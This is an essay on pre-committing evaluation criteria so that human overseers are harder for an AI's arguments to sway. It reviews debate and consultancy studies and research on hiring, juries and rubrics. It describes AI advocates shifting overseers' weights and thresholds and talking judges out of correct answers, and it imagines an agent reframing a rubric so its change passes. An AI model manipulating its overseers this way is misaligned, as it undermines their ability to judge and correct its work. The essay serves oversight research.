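# Fixing Evaluation Criteria Before Human Overseers See AI Arguments

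## How an AI's argument can change the standard as well as the verdict

To fix evaluation criteria in advance, people who oversee AI systems write down what they will judge by and how their judgements will add up to a decision. They do this before reading a system's output or its case for that output. Afterwards they keep to that record, or say openly where and why they departed from it. Employers do something similar when they score job interviews against a prepared guide, as do scientists when they file an analysis plan before seeing their data.

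Here, an overseer is a person who must approve, reject, rank or score what an AI system produces. Examples include an engineer who decides whether to merge a coding agent's change and a rater whose preferences a developer uses to train a model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An overseer can check short, simple work by redoing it, but this is impractical when the work runs to thousands of lines or requires expertise the overseer lacks. The research field of scalable oversight addresses this problem. Its aim, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), is to let people verify the output of models more capable than themselves. The paper adds that even a highly trained evaluator may assume the model is good at the task being tested, since nobody would pay to evaluate a system they thought useless.

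An overseer who cannot redo an AI system's work has to rely on accompanying material, such as the summary, the rationale and the answers to follow-up questions, which the same system often wrote. Exposure is the moment when the overseer first sees the output or the argument for it. After exposure, it is hard to separate the overseer's own view of what matters from the view that the argument supports.

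### Four routes from an argument to a verdict

Suppose a coding agent proposes a change to a hospital's appointment system. The overseer cares about whether the change is correct, whether the hospital could undo it, and how much staff time it saves. Each of these is a criterion, a quality that counts for or against an output. A rubric lists the criteria in writing and describes what earns each score, here from 0 to 10. A weight is a criterion's share of the total, say 50% for correctness, 30% for reversibility and 20% for time saved. The decision rule turns scores into a verdict. This overseer approves if the weighted total is at least 7, though a rule can also include a minimum score on a single criterion. In symbols, with weights *w* that sum to 1, scores *s* and a threshold *T*, the overseer approves when *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ ≥ *T*.

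Before reading the agent's argument, the overseer gives the change 8 for correctness, 3 for reversibility and 9 for time saved. The weighted total is 4.0 + 0.9 + 1.8 = 6.7, so the change fails. Once the overseer has read the argument, any one of four shifts is enough to reverse the decision.

| What the argument changes | What the overseer comes to accept | Total | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
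| Nothing | The first assessment stands | 6.7 | 7.0 | Reject |
| A belief about the facts | A nightly backup exists, so reversibility earns 5 | 7.3 | 7.0 | Approve |
| The score on a criterion | A six-hour recovery, known all along, is tolerable and earns 4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Approve |
| The weight of a criterion | Time saved deserves 30% and reversibility only 20% | 7.3 | 7.0 | Approve |
| The threshold for approval | A pilot project needs only 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | Approve |

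A colleague can check whether the backup exists, but not whether time saved "really" deserves a 30% weight. Changing the weight or the threshold can change the verdict without any disputed fact, and an auditor who went through the last two approvals line by line would find no false statement in either. The score is partly checkable, depending on how specific the rubric is. A rule that a recovery time above one hour earns at most 3 leaves little room for the argument about six hours to change the score, while a rubric that says only "reasonably reversible" leaves plenty.

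Of the four routes, researchers have documented changes of belief better than the other three. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 language models, including accuracy checks on 466,769 of the models' claims. Training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of dialogues about conspiracy theories, 584 people whose belief had fallen explained what had persuaded them. Most cited the AI's tailored facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer cited its trustworthiness or expertise. So people respond to evidence, or to what looks like it, which helps an overseer only as far as the evidence is sound.

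The most suggestive experiment on whether arguments change the weight people give each criterion comes from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A persuader, either a person or OpenAI's reasoning model o3, tried to win a human target over to one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three attributes, which for AI policy were the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. In the third experiment, a survey first recorded which attributes the targets wanted more or less of. Moore and colleagues then calculated what a strictly rational chooser with those stated values would have picked, given the same information. o3 won 66% of its 41 games, but the rational chooser would have picked its proposal in only 12%. Human persuaders won 45% of their games, compared with 4% for the rational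 chooser. Moore and colleagues infer that persuaders were changing how much the targets cared about each attribute. In one transcript, o3 appeared to try this by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Nobody asked the targets for their values again afterwards. The rational chooser also kept its first preference whenever two options tied, whereas a person with nothing to lose might go along with the persuader. And in the second experiment, where targets played a role with values assigned by the researchers, the model's gap was already 49 percentage points, compared with 54 in the third. Much of the gap may therefore come from something other than reweighting.

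The only evidence on thresholds is an analogy, since it comes from moral ratings rather than rules for approving software. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of those acts with a chatbot instructed to move their ratings. Where the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it pushed for strictness, which happened with 26 of those who completed the follow-up, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot barely moved. People were judging the same undisputed facts, but more leniently or more strictly. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings also tend to drift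 when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this drift as the explanation.

### Why it is hard to notice from the inside

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Someone who already likes an option searches harder for points in its favour and judges points against it more strictly. Each step is defensible on its own, so the whole process feels like ordinary deliberation. Confirmation bias is the related tendency of people to favour information that fits what they already believe, whether or not they want it to be true.

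Overseers who choose or reweight criteria after seeing an AI's argument, so that the criteria support a conclusion they already favour, are engaging in post-hoc rationalization, which psychologists have also studied in hiring decisions. This is easy to do with weights and thresholds. An overseer who warms to the hospital change can approve it without believing anything false, just by coming to feel that staff time matters more than it first seemed. If the overseer never wrote down the original 30% weight for reversibility, they have nothing to compare the new figure with and may sincerely believe the weight was always 20%.

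Teng and colleagues' participants rated the persuading chatbot and the neutral one as about equally convincing, which suggests but does not prove that they missed the attempt to influence them. People judging AI arguments seem little better at noticing influence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that style of argument alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on the same evidence, and that only 30% of judges could say which side was using it.

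### What human judges did when AI systems argued

Scalable oversight researchers have tested human judges in two main formats. In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which is correct about half the time, and the judge knows only that it might be wrong. Consultancy began as a baseline for evaluating debate, but it is closer to ordinary use, where, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one person often decides whether to accept one model's answer.

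Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an early success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The AI advocates had the text and could show the judges verified quotations from it. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, in which they heard from a lone advocate. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers reached 60%. The lone advocate probably helped because judges started with almost no information and could trust the quotations. When AI models served as judges, making the advocates more persuasive raised accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy.

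People rarely come to a real decision without prior opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose a subject on which judges already had views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, and had them judge factual claims about the disease as true or false. The judges answered before and after three rounds of either a debate between AI advocates or a discussion with just one, and the advocates cited sources in both formats. Each format produced 448 sessions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, a gain of 6.9 points. With a single advocate, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, a difference of six correct answers (1.3 points before rounding).

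That near-zero average combines large shifts in opposite directions. Rahman and colleagues also split the consultancy sessions by whether the advocate was right. The share of correct judges rose from about 62% to 84% when the advocate argued for the truth, and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. In the 140 sessions where a judge began with the right answer and the advocate argued against it, half the judges abandoned the right answer.

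The newest test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), has the same design. Across five experiments, 507 people answered questions about scientific and technical developments that most of the public does not know well, such as mirror-image molecules. Each participant recorded an answer and a confidence level, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and answered again. Among the 92 judges who saw a debate and then answered the same question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the two groups differ somewhat more in their gains than in their final accuracy.

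The average confidence of judges with a consultant rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but they became no more accurate. Debate judges' confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and with some justification. An overseer's increased confidence is therefore poor evidence that the conversation helped.

Reading arguments for both sides does not reliably solve this problem either. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions on which an AI model was right 75% of the time, and had half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This did not improve overall accuracy, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most.

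All of these experiments posed questions with a known right answer. Truth was the only criterion, so the AI could not change how overseers weighed different criteria or lower the threshold an answer had to meet. The experiments show how far an AI advocate can move a human verdict, mostly by changing what the person believes. They don't show how much further it could move the verdict when the overseer must also decide what standard to apply.

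### What an overseer gives up by deciding early

Pre-commitment means fixing and recording the criteria, weights and decision rule before overseers see the AI's argument. Its scientific counterpart is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. Any departure from the recorded criteria or plan is a deviation, whether or not anyone discloses it.

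Pre-commitment lets overseers keep listening to the AI and changing their beliefs. The overseer of the hospital system can learn about the nightly backup and raise the reversibility score, but the 30% weight and the 7 stay fixed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges would have done very slightly better by ignoring the lone advocate, but only because it was wrong about half the time by design. If the same rates of persuasion held elsewhere, listening would improve decisions on average once the advocate was right more than about 52% of the time, and people generally deploy systems that do better than that.

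Fixing criteria early makes it harder for an agent to talk an overseer into changing them, but it also makes it harder to correct criteria that were wrong. Suppose the agent's explanation mentions in passing that the new booking form drops the field where nurses record that a patient needs an interpreter. The overseer had not listed patient access as a criterion, so the change might pass under the rubric as written. A sensible overseer would want to amend the rubric. Evaluators' standards often change in this way as they look at the outputs they are evaluating, which researchers call criteria drift. But on paper, an overseer who adds a criterion for interpreters looks the same as one who decides that staff time deserves 30% after all, because both changed the standard after reading the agent's account and both could give a reason.

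## Whether committing first stops people from bending their criteria

Fixing a rubric early gives up chances to improve it, so it is worthwhile only if the commitment keeps people from bending their standards. Psychologists have tested this most directly in hiring and in the evaluation of scientific studies. Research on mock juries is less direct because a judge supplies the standard. On balance, the evidence favours committing first, but there isn't much of it, and the best-known experiment looks weaker now than when it was published.

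### Choosing a police chief

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for the job of police chief, and varied the applicants' sex and credentials. The 73 evaluators in the first experiment rated formal education as more important for the job when the male applicant had it than when he didn't, but they did not do this for female applicants. The evaluators saw the same traits in male and female applicants, so stereotypes had changed how important they considered the qualification, not what they believed about the person. An overseer who raises the weight of staff time in the hospital example also changes the importance of a criterion.

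The third experiment tested a remedy on 117 people. Some rated the importance of the hiring criteria before they learned whether the applicant was a man or a woman, and others rated them afterwards. Men who rated the criteria afterwards favoured the male applicant: their average evaluation of him was one standard deviation higher than that of the woman (*d* = 1.00). Standard deviation is the usual measure of how much individual evaluations vary. Among men who rated the criteria first, the gap was only 0.14 standard deviations.

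Nothing obliged these men to use the criteria they had stated, and no decision rule converted their ratings into a choice. One of them could have called education vital, learned that the educated applicant was a woman, and turned her down anyway. If the result is right, just stating criteria restrains people a good deal, at least in the short run.

A sample of 117 people is small for this conclusion. If they were spread evenly over men and women, the two timings and the two applicants, each effect size compares about 15 men with another 15. A rough calculation then gives a 95% range of 0.2 to 1.8 for the men who rated the criteria afterwards, and −0.6 to 0.9 for those who rated them first. These ranges are so wide that chance could explain much of the difference between the two effect sizes.

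### What the replication did and did not retest

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, revisited the police chief experiment in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), using a study designed to have much more statistical power. The study combined materials from the first 2005 experiment with some from a 2007 follow-up, in which Uhlmann and Cohen had reported that people who felt objective relied more on their sexist beliefs.

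The original bias did not reappear. Men slightly favoured the female applicant (*d* = −0.13, where positive values mean a preference for the man), and women showed almost no preference (*d* = 0.02). Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected men to discriminate against the woman.

The applicant's sex also had no overall effect on which criteria people considered important. Evaluators who saw themselves as highly objective did adjust their criteria, but in the woman's favour, the opposite of the original pattern.

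Tierney and colleagues retested the bias but did not repeat the 2005 comparison between rating the criteria first and rating them afterwards, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that committing first helps. It does weaken the finding indirectly. Uhlmann and Cohen's evidence for commitment was that a large bias nearly vanished, and if the bias was never that large, commitment had less to remove. The bias may also have been real in 2005 and faded since. Tierney and colleagues mention changing attitudes, and they found that people who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour women, perhaps to avoid looking sexist. The case for commitment from hiring rests on one comparison in one small experiment, which is too little evidence for an organisation to expect the same drop from 1.00 to 0.14.

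Other research supports the more general idea that people revalue qualifications to suit a candidate they already prefer. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of employment and college admissions decisions, covering both gender and race. Participants inflated the value of whichever qualifications gave their preferred candidate an advantage. The researchers call this casuistry and argue that it lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

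In some of the studies participants favoured a candidate from their own group, and in others a candidate from a different one. This makes the 2020 reversal less puzzling, because people bend their criteria towards whomever they want to choose, and that preference can change over 15 years. An overseer of AI systems probably has no stake in the sex of a police chief, but may well prefer the output with the most fluent explanation, or the one that would finish the project on time.

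### Choosing a research method before seeing the results

Better evidence for commitment comes from a psychology dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019). Study 6, the last in the dissertation, comes closest to an overseer's situation. Its participants were parents who had chosen home care or day care for their children, and people who expected to have children later. They read about scientific studies of how the two kinds of care affect child development.

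The studies used two different methods. In random assignment, chance determines which kind of care a child receives. In statistical matching, researchers compare similar children who are already in different kinds of care. Both methods have defenders, so a reader who dislikes a result can usually find a respectable objection to the method behind it. Ebersole asked some participants which method they considered more valid before they learned the studies' results.

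Participants who had not committed to a method in advance rejected the methods and findings of studies that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Among those who had, Ebersole found no relation between initial beliefs and evaluations of the evidence. Participants in this second group also changed their beliefs about child care more in response to what they read. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and reproduced the main result. They describe the influence of prior beliefs as "eliminated" in one place and "attenuated" in another, and "attenuated" is the safer description.

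An overseer could similarly decide whether automated tests or a manual walkthrough is better evidence that a booking system works, before learning which of them the coding agent's change passed.

The study is less informative about wishful thinking. What people believe about child care usually matches what they hope to hear, which makes it hard to tell which of the two is distorting their judgement. Tierney and colleagues therefore looked at participants who thought home care was better for children but used day care or expected to. These people hoped the research would contradict what they believed. A 2011 paper that Uhlmann co-wrote had found that such people's judgements followed their hopes. In Ebersole's much larger sample, their judgements followed their beliefs. Hopes had no detectable effect on how people judged the studies, so there was no effect for commitment to reduce. Study 6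 therefore supports pre-commitment as a restraint on prior beliefs, but it leaves open how well commitment restrains someone who badly wants a particular answer, which is the more worrying case when an overseer faces a deadline.

The reanalysis also compared actual parents with future ones. Actual parents had already made the choice, and their higher stakes could have made them more careful and so less biased, or more defensive and so more biased. The two groups were about equally biased, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to apply the result outside a laboratory.

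It is less clear that the committed participants judged *better*. Tierney and colleagues point out that it is arguably rational to evaluate new evidence in the light of old beliefs. Suppose a parent is 80% sure that home care is better and thinks a certain research method has an even chance of being sound. Suppose also that a sound study always gives the right answer, while an unsound one is right half the time. If the study finds against home care, the parent should lower the chance that it is sound from 50% to 29%, because a sound study would produce that finding only if the parent were wrong. If it finds in favour of home care, the chance should rise to 62%. A logical parent would therefore trust the study more if it supported their existing belief, and committing in advance rules out this reasonable adjustment along with the unreasonable ones.

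This defence works for beliefs about which methods are reliable, but not for the weights people give to criteria. An applicant's sex is no evidence about what a police chief needs, and large savings in staff time from a software change are no evidence that staff time matters more than the overseer thought. A commitment that stops people from changing weights for reasons like these doesn't make their judgments less accurate.

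Ebersole's earlier studies tested commitment to a prediction rather than to a standard. Participants did a difficult anagram task and reported how well they expected to do, either before or after the task. Those who answered afterwards gave "predictions" closer to their actual scores, which is consistent with hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew the outcome all along. Those who committed to a prediction beforehand saw a larger gap between their predictions and their scores, and they revised their beliefs about their verbal ability more.

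More revision is probably an improvement if people normally revise too little. McDiarmid (2021) followed 1,096 psychologists who learned the results of large attempts to replicate published findings. They revised their beliefs towards the new results, but by less than they should have according to a Bayesian calculation, which combines old and new evidence using the rules of probability.

### When a judge supplies the standard

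Overseers often apply a rubric that someone else wrote, much as jurors apply a standard of proof that a judge gives them. Psychologists have studied whether jurors keep to that standard and whether the timing of the judge's instruction matters.

MacCoun (1984), in *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, draws on a model in which a juror convicts if *X*, the perceived weight of the evidence against the defendant, exceeds *c*, the amount of evidence the juror requires. An irrelevant fact, such as the victim's good looks, could change the verdict by changing either *X* or *c*. MacCoun proposes that such facts change *c* by altering how bad a wrongful conviction or a wrongful acquittal seems.

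Decision theory shows how this could happen. Let *a* be the harm of convicting an innocent person, *b* the harm of acquitting a guilty one, and *p* the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt. Convicting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and acquitting has an expected harm of *pb*. Convicting is therefore the better choice when *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should require a probability above 90%. If sympathy for the victim makes a wrongful acquittal seem three times as bad as before, the required probability falls to 9/12, or 75%, even though the juror's view of the evidence hasn't changed.

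Earlier experiments by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, which MacCoun reviews, fit this account. Mock jurors required less evidence to convict when the victim was attractive and had taken precautions against the crime. They convicted less often when the penalty was severe, apparently because they demanded more proof. The researchers inferred these thresholds from jurors' verdicts and confidence. Still, the thresholds are closer to an overseer's approval threshold than the moral ratings that people changed after talking to a chatbot.

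In MacCoun's own experiment, 321 people took part in a simulated trial for car theft. Individual jurors convicted more often when told to judge by the "preponderance" of the evidence than when told to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The attractiveness of the defendant and the victim made no detectable difference to these individual verdicts. After deliberation, however, groups were less likely to convict an attractive defendant, and the model's estimates suggested that they held the prosecution to a stricter standard. The result is messy because the perceived weight of the evidence tended in the other direction, but it raises the possibility that people who accept a standard when working alone will loosen or tighten it when they discuss the case.

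If early commitment matters, jurors should do better when they hear the standard before the evidence. *Schematic processing and the timing of requirements of proof instructions* (Wanshula, 1991) tested this with 240 people who watched a videotaped trial and heard the instructions on proof before the evidence, after it, or at both points. Timing had no effect on verdicts. Hearing the instructions late also did not make jurors' thresholds for conviction vary more widely, though one might expect it to, since they could have settled on their own standards by then.

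The timing of the standard didn't matter, but the jurors weren't ignoring their instructions. A stricter definition of reasonable doubt led them to set higher thresholds and to give more lenient verdicts a week later.

Repeating the criteria may matter more than stating them early. Cruse and Browne (1987), in *Reasoning in a Jury Trial*, gave 60 undergraduates the legal definition of grand larceny before the testimony, after it, at both points, or not at all. Students who heard the definition at any point convicted less often than those who never heard it. Those who heard it twice convicted least, in 12.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for those who heard it only beforehand. These figures are uncertain because each condition had only about 15 students, and fewer convictions are not necessarily more accurate ones. It would still be sensible for an overseer to reread the rubric just before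 scoring rather than rely on memory of it from before seeing the AI's arguments.

The most favourable result on timing comes from *Mitigating Jurors' Racial Biases* (*The Yale Law Journal*, 2015). Some mock jurors received instructions designed to reduce racial bias before the evidence, and others received them afterwards. Giving the instructions first lowered judgements of guilt for black defendants, which the article interprets as a reduction in bias.

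Another interpretation is that the early instructions made jurors more lenient in general. Scurich and John (2017), in *Jurors' Presumption of Innocence*, found that an instruction to presume innocence lowered jurors' belief in the defendant's guilt, and that jurors' beliefs before the evidence helped predict their verdicts. So an early instruction can change the verdict by changing jurors' initial beliefs, without holding them to any standard. In the hospital example, a rubric that opens with a warning about unreliable coding agents might lead to more rejections simply because it makes the overseer suspicious.

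The jury studies give little reason to think that receiving somebody else's standard early is enough. They don't contradict Ebersole or Uhlmann and Cohen, because participants in those studies stated their own standards. Organisations that give their overseers a finished rubric could come closer to what worked in Study 6 by asking each overseer to state how they will apply it before they see any output.

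### Why committing might work

The usual explanation is that people need latitude to rationalize. Evaluators who have not said how much education matters can give it whatever weight favors their preferred candidate without contradicting themselves. Stating the weight beforehand removes that freedom. This fits Study 6, where people who had already endorsed a method could no longer comfortably object to it when they disliked its results. It can also fit the jury findings, since "reasonable doubt" is vague enough to leave jurors plenty of latitude whenever they hear it. But because the explanation fits both a success and a failure, neither supports it much.

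The police chief experiment also shows that the explanation is incomplete. Participants were free to ignore their own ratings, so if the effect was real, something must have held them to what they had said, probably a wish to be consistent or at least to look consistent. Consistency pressure may be what makes an unenforced commitment binding, although it is often presented as a rival explanation.

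The same pressure can do harm when people commit to a verdict instead of a standard. Economists have found that people who write down a first estimate before receiving further information end up with less accurate final beliefs. They neglect information that challenges the estimate, apparently because they want to act consistently. An overseer who writes "this will probably fail" before seeing the AI's arguments, rather than a standard such as "reversibility counts for 30%", may then discount good evidence that a backup exists.

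Ebersole's anagram studies seem to point the other way, because writing down a prediction made people revise their beliefs more. This may be because a test score contradicts a prediction outright, whereas further information about an uncertain quantity is easier to play down. Two of Ebersole's follow-up studies support this explanation. One found that the extra revision did not come from people misremembering their initial ratings of their ability, and the other traced it to the larger gap between prediction and outcome. If so, a written commitment helps partly by making a mismatch hard to overlook, whether or not the person feels any duty to be consistent.

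A simpler possibility is that someone who has just thought about what a police chief needs reads the application more carefully and relies less on stereotypes. Wanshula's results are weak evidence against this, because jurors who heard the standard early recognised no more of the evidence afterwards than those who heard it late. But those jurors only listened to a standard, and choosing one's own criteria may focus attention more. In the 2005 experiment both groups rated the criteria, so the committed group did not simply think about them more. But it rated them earlier, when doing so could still guide its reading.

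An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a group that thinks hard about the criteria before exposure but doesn't settle on any. If that group resisted bias as well as people who had committed themselves, attention to the criteria would explain the benefit, and a few minutes' reflection might work as well as a formal record. If only the committed group resisted bias, the record would matter, and who sees it might matter too. Until someone runs that experiment, an overseer has reason to both think hard about the criteria and record them.

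### When someone argues for a different standard

None of these experiments included an opponent who tried to change the participants' standards. The job applications contained no argument that education is overrated in a police chief, and no one argued for statistical matching in the child care studies. In the trials, researchers varied the judge's instructions, not a lawyer's attempts to reinterpret them. Participants who bent their criteria had to think of their own excuses.

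An AI system that explains its output can give the overseer an excuse for bending their criteria, fit it to their stated rubric and answer objections to it. If commitment works by making inconsistency uncomfortable, the system can argue that the new weight is consistent with what the overseer meant all along. It might say that the hospital wanted reversibility only to protect its staff from disruption, so saving staff time serves the same purpose. An overseer could accept this and approve the change without feeling they had broken a commitment.

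AI advocates arguing without an opponent have already talked many judges out of correct answers, even on questions of fact. Committing to criteria first might help more against this pressure than it did in the hiring and child care studies, because judges would otherwise bend their criteria more. Judges might also abandon the commitment sooner, and only a trial with AI arguments can show which happens.

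## Writing the rubric before any output is seen

If a rubric requires only that changes be "reasonably reversible", an AI system can still argue for its own meaning of "reasonably". Much of the work of fixing criteria in advance is therefore wording them precisely.

### From a purpose to a working draft

The overseer starts by writing down the decision the rubric is for, such as "Decide whether this change goes live in all twelve clinics on Monday." This is more useful than the looser "Evaluate the agent's change" because it makes clear that a mistake would be widespread and that nobody needs to score the elegance of the code. If someone later argues for leniency because this is only a pilot, the overseer can see that they are talking about a different decision.

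The overseer next lists what a good output must do. The list can draw on the request the agent received, the rules that apply to the work and the failures of earlier projects, but not on the output itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) imposed this restriction on the experts who wrote the rubrics for *RubricBench*, a test of AI judges. The experts saw a user's instruction to an AI model but not the answers they would later compare. They also wrote down requirements that the instruction only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them. Similarly, the hospital's request implies that a new booking form will keep everything nurses already record. If the overseer had written that down, the rubric would have covered the missing interpreter field.

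The overseer then turns each item into a criterion, merging duplicates and dropping anything that could not affect the decision. Each criterion should contain a single requirement, because nobody can score "fast and reversible" consistently when a change is only one of the two.

A criterion also needs a description of what earns each score. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario notes in its guide to drafting rubrics that three to five levels are most common (HEQCO, 2020). For reversibility, the hospital might allow only four scores on its 0-to-10 scale.

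| Score | What the overseer has to find |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff have no tested way to restore the old system |
| 3 | Staff can restore it, but this takes more than an hour |
| 5 | Staff can restore it within an hour, but lose bookings made since the last backup |
| 10 | Staff can restore it within an hour and lose no bookings |

On this scale, evidence of a nightly backup can raise the score from 3 to 5 only if the backup lets staff restore the system within the hour.

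Finally, the overseer tries the rubric on old or invented outputs, ideally alongside a colleague who scores them separately. Where their scores differ, the wording probably needs work. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, proposes a stricter check, in which the overseer looks for two kinds of counterexample: outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. For example, an invented change might pass every test, save an hour a day and be easy to undo, yet show one patient's appointments to another. If it scores well, the rubric lacks a criterion for privacy. The overseer can use old outputs from the same AI system, but not the one awaiting a decision.

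### Rewriting "well reasoned"

Suppose the draft includes the criterion "The agent's explanation is well reasoned". One overseer might take this to mean logical, another thorough and a third convincing, and being convinced is exactly the reaction the procedure is supposed to keep in check. It helps to ask why the explanation counts at all. If the answer is that the hospital's technicians will rely on it when something breaks, the overseer can replace the criterion with requirements like these:

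- The explanation lists every part of the booking system that the change alters, and the list matches the record of changes.
- Each claim about how the system will behave comes with a test result, log or line of code that a technician can open.
- When the overseer picks three of these claims at random, the evidence supports all three.
- The explanation names at least one way the change could fail and what staff would notice first.
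- The explanation claims no more than the tests covered. If the agent tested one clinic's schedule, it doesn't promise that all twelve will work.

An overseer can answer these questions yes or no without deciding whether the explanation is persuasive, though the third and fifth still take some judgement. One drawback of the rewriting is that a dull explanation can pass while an insightful one fails because it lacks a log file. But the dull one may well be better for technicians repairing a booking system at night.

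Graders agree more when they know what to look for. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) measured agreement on physics exams separately for each criterion, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders' scores match perfectly and close to 0 when they have little in common. Human graders reached 0.93 on whether a student had recognised the relevant concepts of motion and 0.89 on converting vectors, but only 0.63 on whether the student had extracted the relevant information from the problem and 0.41 on mathematical procedures. Agreement on mathematical procedures was low probably because graders still had to decide how much credit a partly correct procedure deserved. A criterion can leave that decision open even when its subject is as precise and seemingly objective as mathematics.

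### Do rubrics make judgements better?

Education researchers distinguish between a grade's reliability, which includes whether different graders would agree on it, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a rubric rewards length, two graders could agree perfectly and both give the wrong grade.

The evidence on reliability is fairly encouraging. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) reports that studies tend to find rubrics can lead graders to a relatively common interpretation of students' work. On validity, it identifies clear and appropriate language as a central concern and calls for more research. *What do we know about rubrics used in higher education?*, which compares three literature reviews covering 142 papers, finds no conclusive scientific answer to how universities should create and validate a rubric. The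 drafting steps above are therefore based more on experience and common sense than on experiments.

One experiment did test whether a specific rubric reduces a known bias. The education researcher David Quinn published it in 2020 and describes it in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He showed 1,549 teachers a short piece of writing, supposedly by a second-grade boy, about his weekend. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was either Dashawn, suggesting that the writer was Black, or Connor, suggesting that he was white.

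The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what grade level meant. About 35% of those who saw the white child's version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Black child's, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The same teachers then rated how well the writer recounted an event, using a four-point rubric that ranged from failing to recount it to providing "a well-elaborated recount". About 37% of each group gave one of the top two ratings, and the gap nearly disappeared.

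The result is encouraging but less precise than it looks. If half the teachers saw each version, a rough calculation gives a 95% range of almost zero to about 9 points for the first gap, and up to about 5 points in either direction for the gap when teachers used the rubric. Quinn acknowledges that the different lengths of the two scales may have affected how much bias each could detect. The rubric also covered a narrower question. Teachers who thought less of the Black child's spelling or vocabulary had nowhere to record it, so the rubric may have kept their bias out of the score without changing what they thought. That would still be useful to an overseer, provided the narrower question is the right one.

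Every teacher used the rubric only after reading the writing and giving it a general rating, so the experiment did not test whether seeing the criteria first helps. It does suggest that specific wording can restrain people who have already formed an impression. It therefore complements the child care study, in which people committed themselves early but had no detailed rubric.

Quinn's teachers had no training in using the rubric, but their task was simple. Quinn notes earlier research suggesting that rubrics improve reliability only if teachers learn how to use them. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) report in *Using rubrics for formative purposes* that in the studies where rubrics helped students' performance most, teachers explained both what the rubric meant and how to use it. An organisation that gives its overseers a finished rubric should probably work through a few examples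 with them.

### Can a list of criteria capture quality?

Sadler argues that even carefully written rubrics can fail on complex work. Experts often judge an essay or design as a whole and only afterwards identify the qualities that explain their judgment. Any manageable list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from published lists without exhausting the possibilities. Some qualities that experts recognise may be impossible to put into words, and some criteria become apparent only when a particular piece of work makes them relevant. So a grader may find a piece brilliant even if it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even if it does well on all of them.

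According to Sadler, graders who notice that a rubric's total doesn't match their overall impression often trust the impression and adjust the scores on individual criteria until the total agrees with it. To a student, the completed rubric looks like the reasoning behind the grade, even though the grade came first. This is a serious problem for pre-commitment, because an overseer who did the same would produce a record that appears to follow the criteria when the decision was made on other grounds.

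Defenders of rubrics reply that the critics have little evidence. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, analysed 27 publications and found that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Sadler's own observations came from conversations with academics, which can show that graders sometimes adjust scores but not how often. Defenders also say, according to a summary of the review in the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, that most of the remaining criticisms disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve rather than to grade them. This second defence doesn't help an overseer, who has to reach a verdict.

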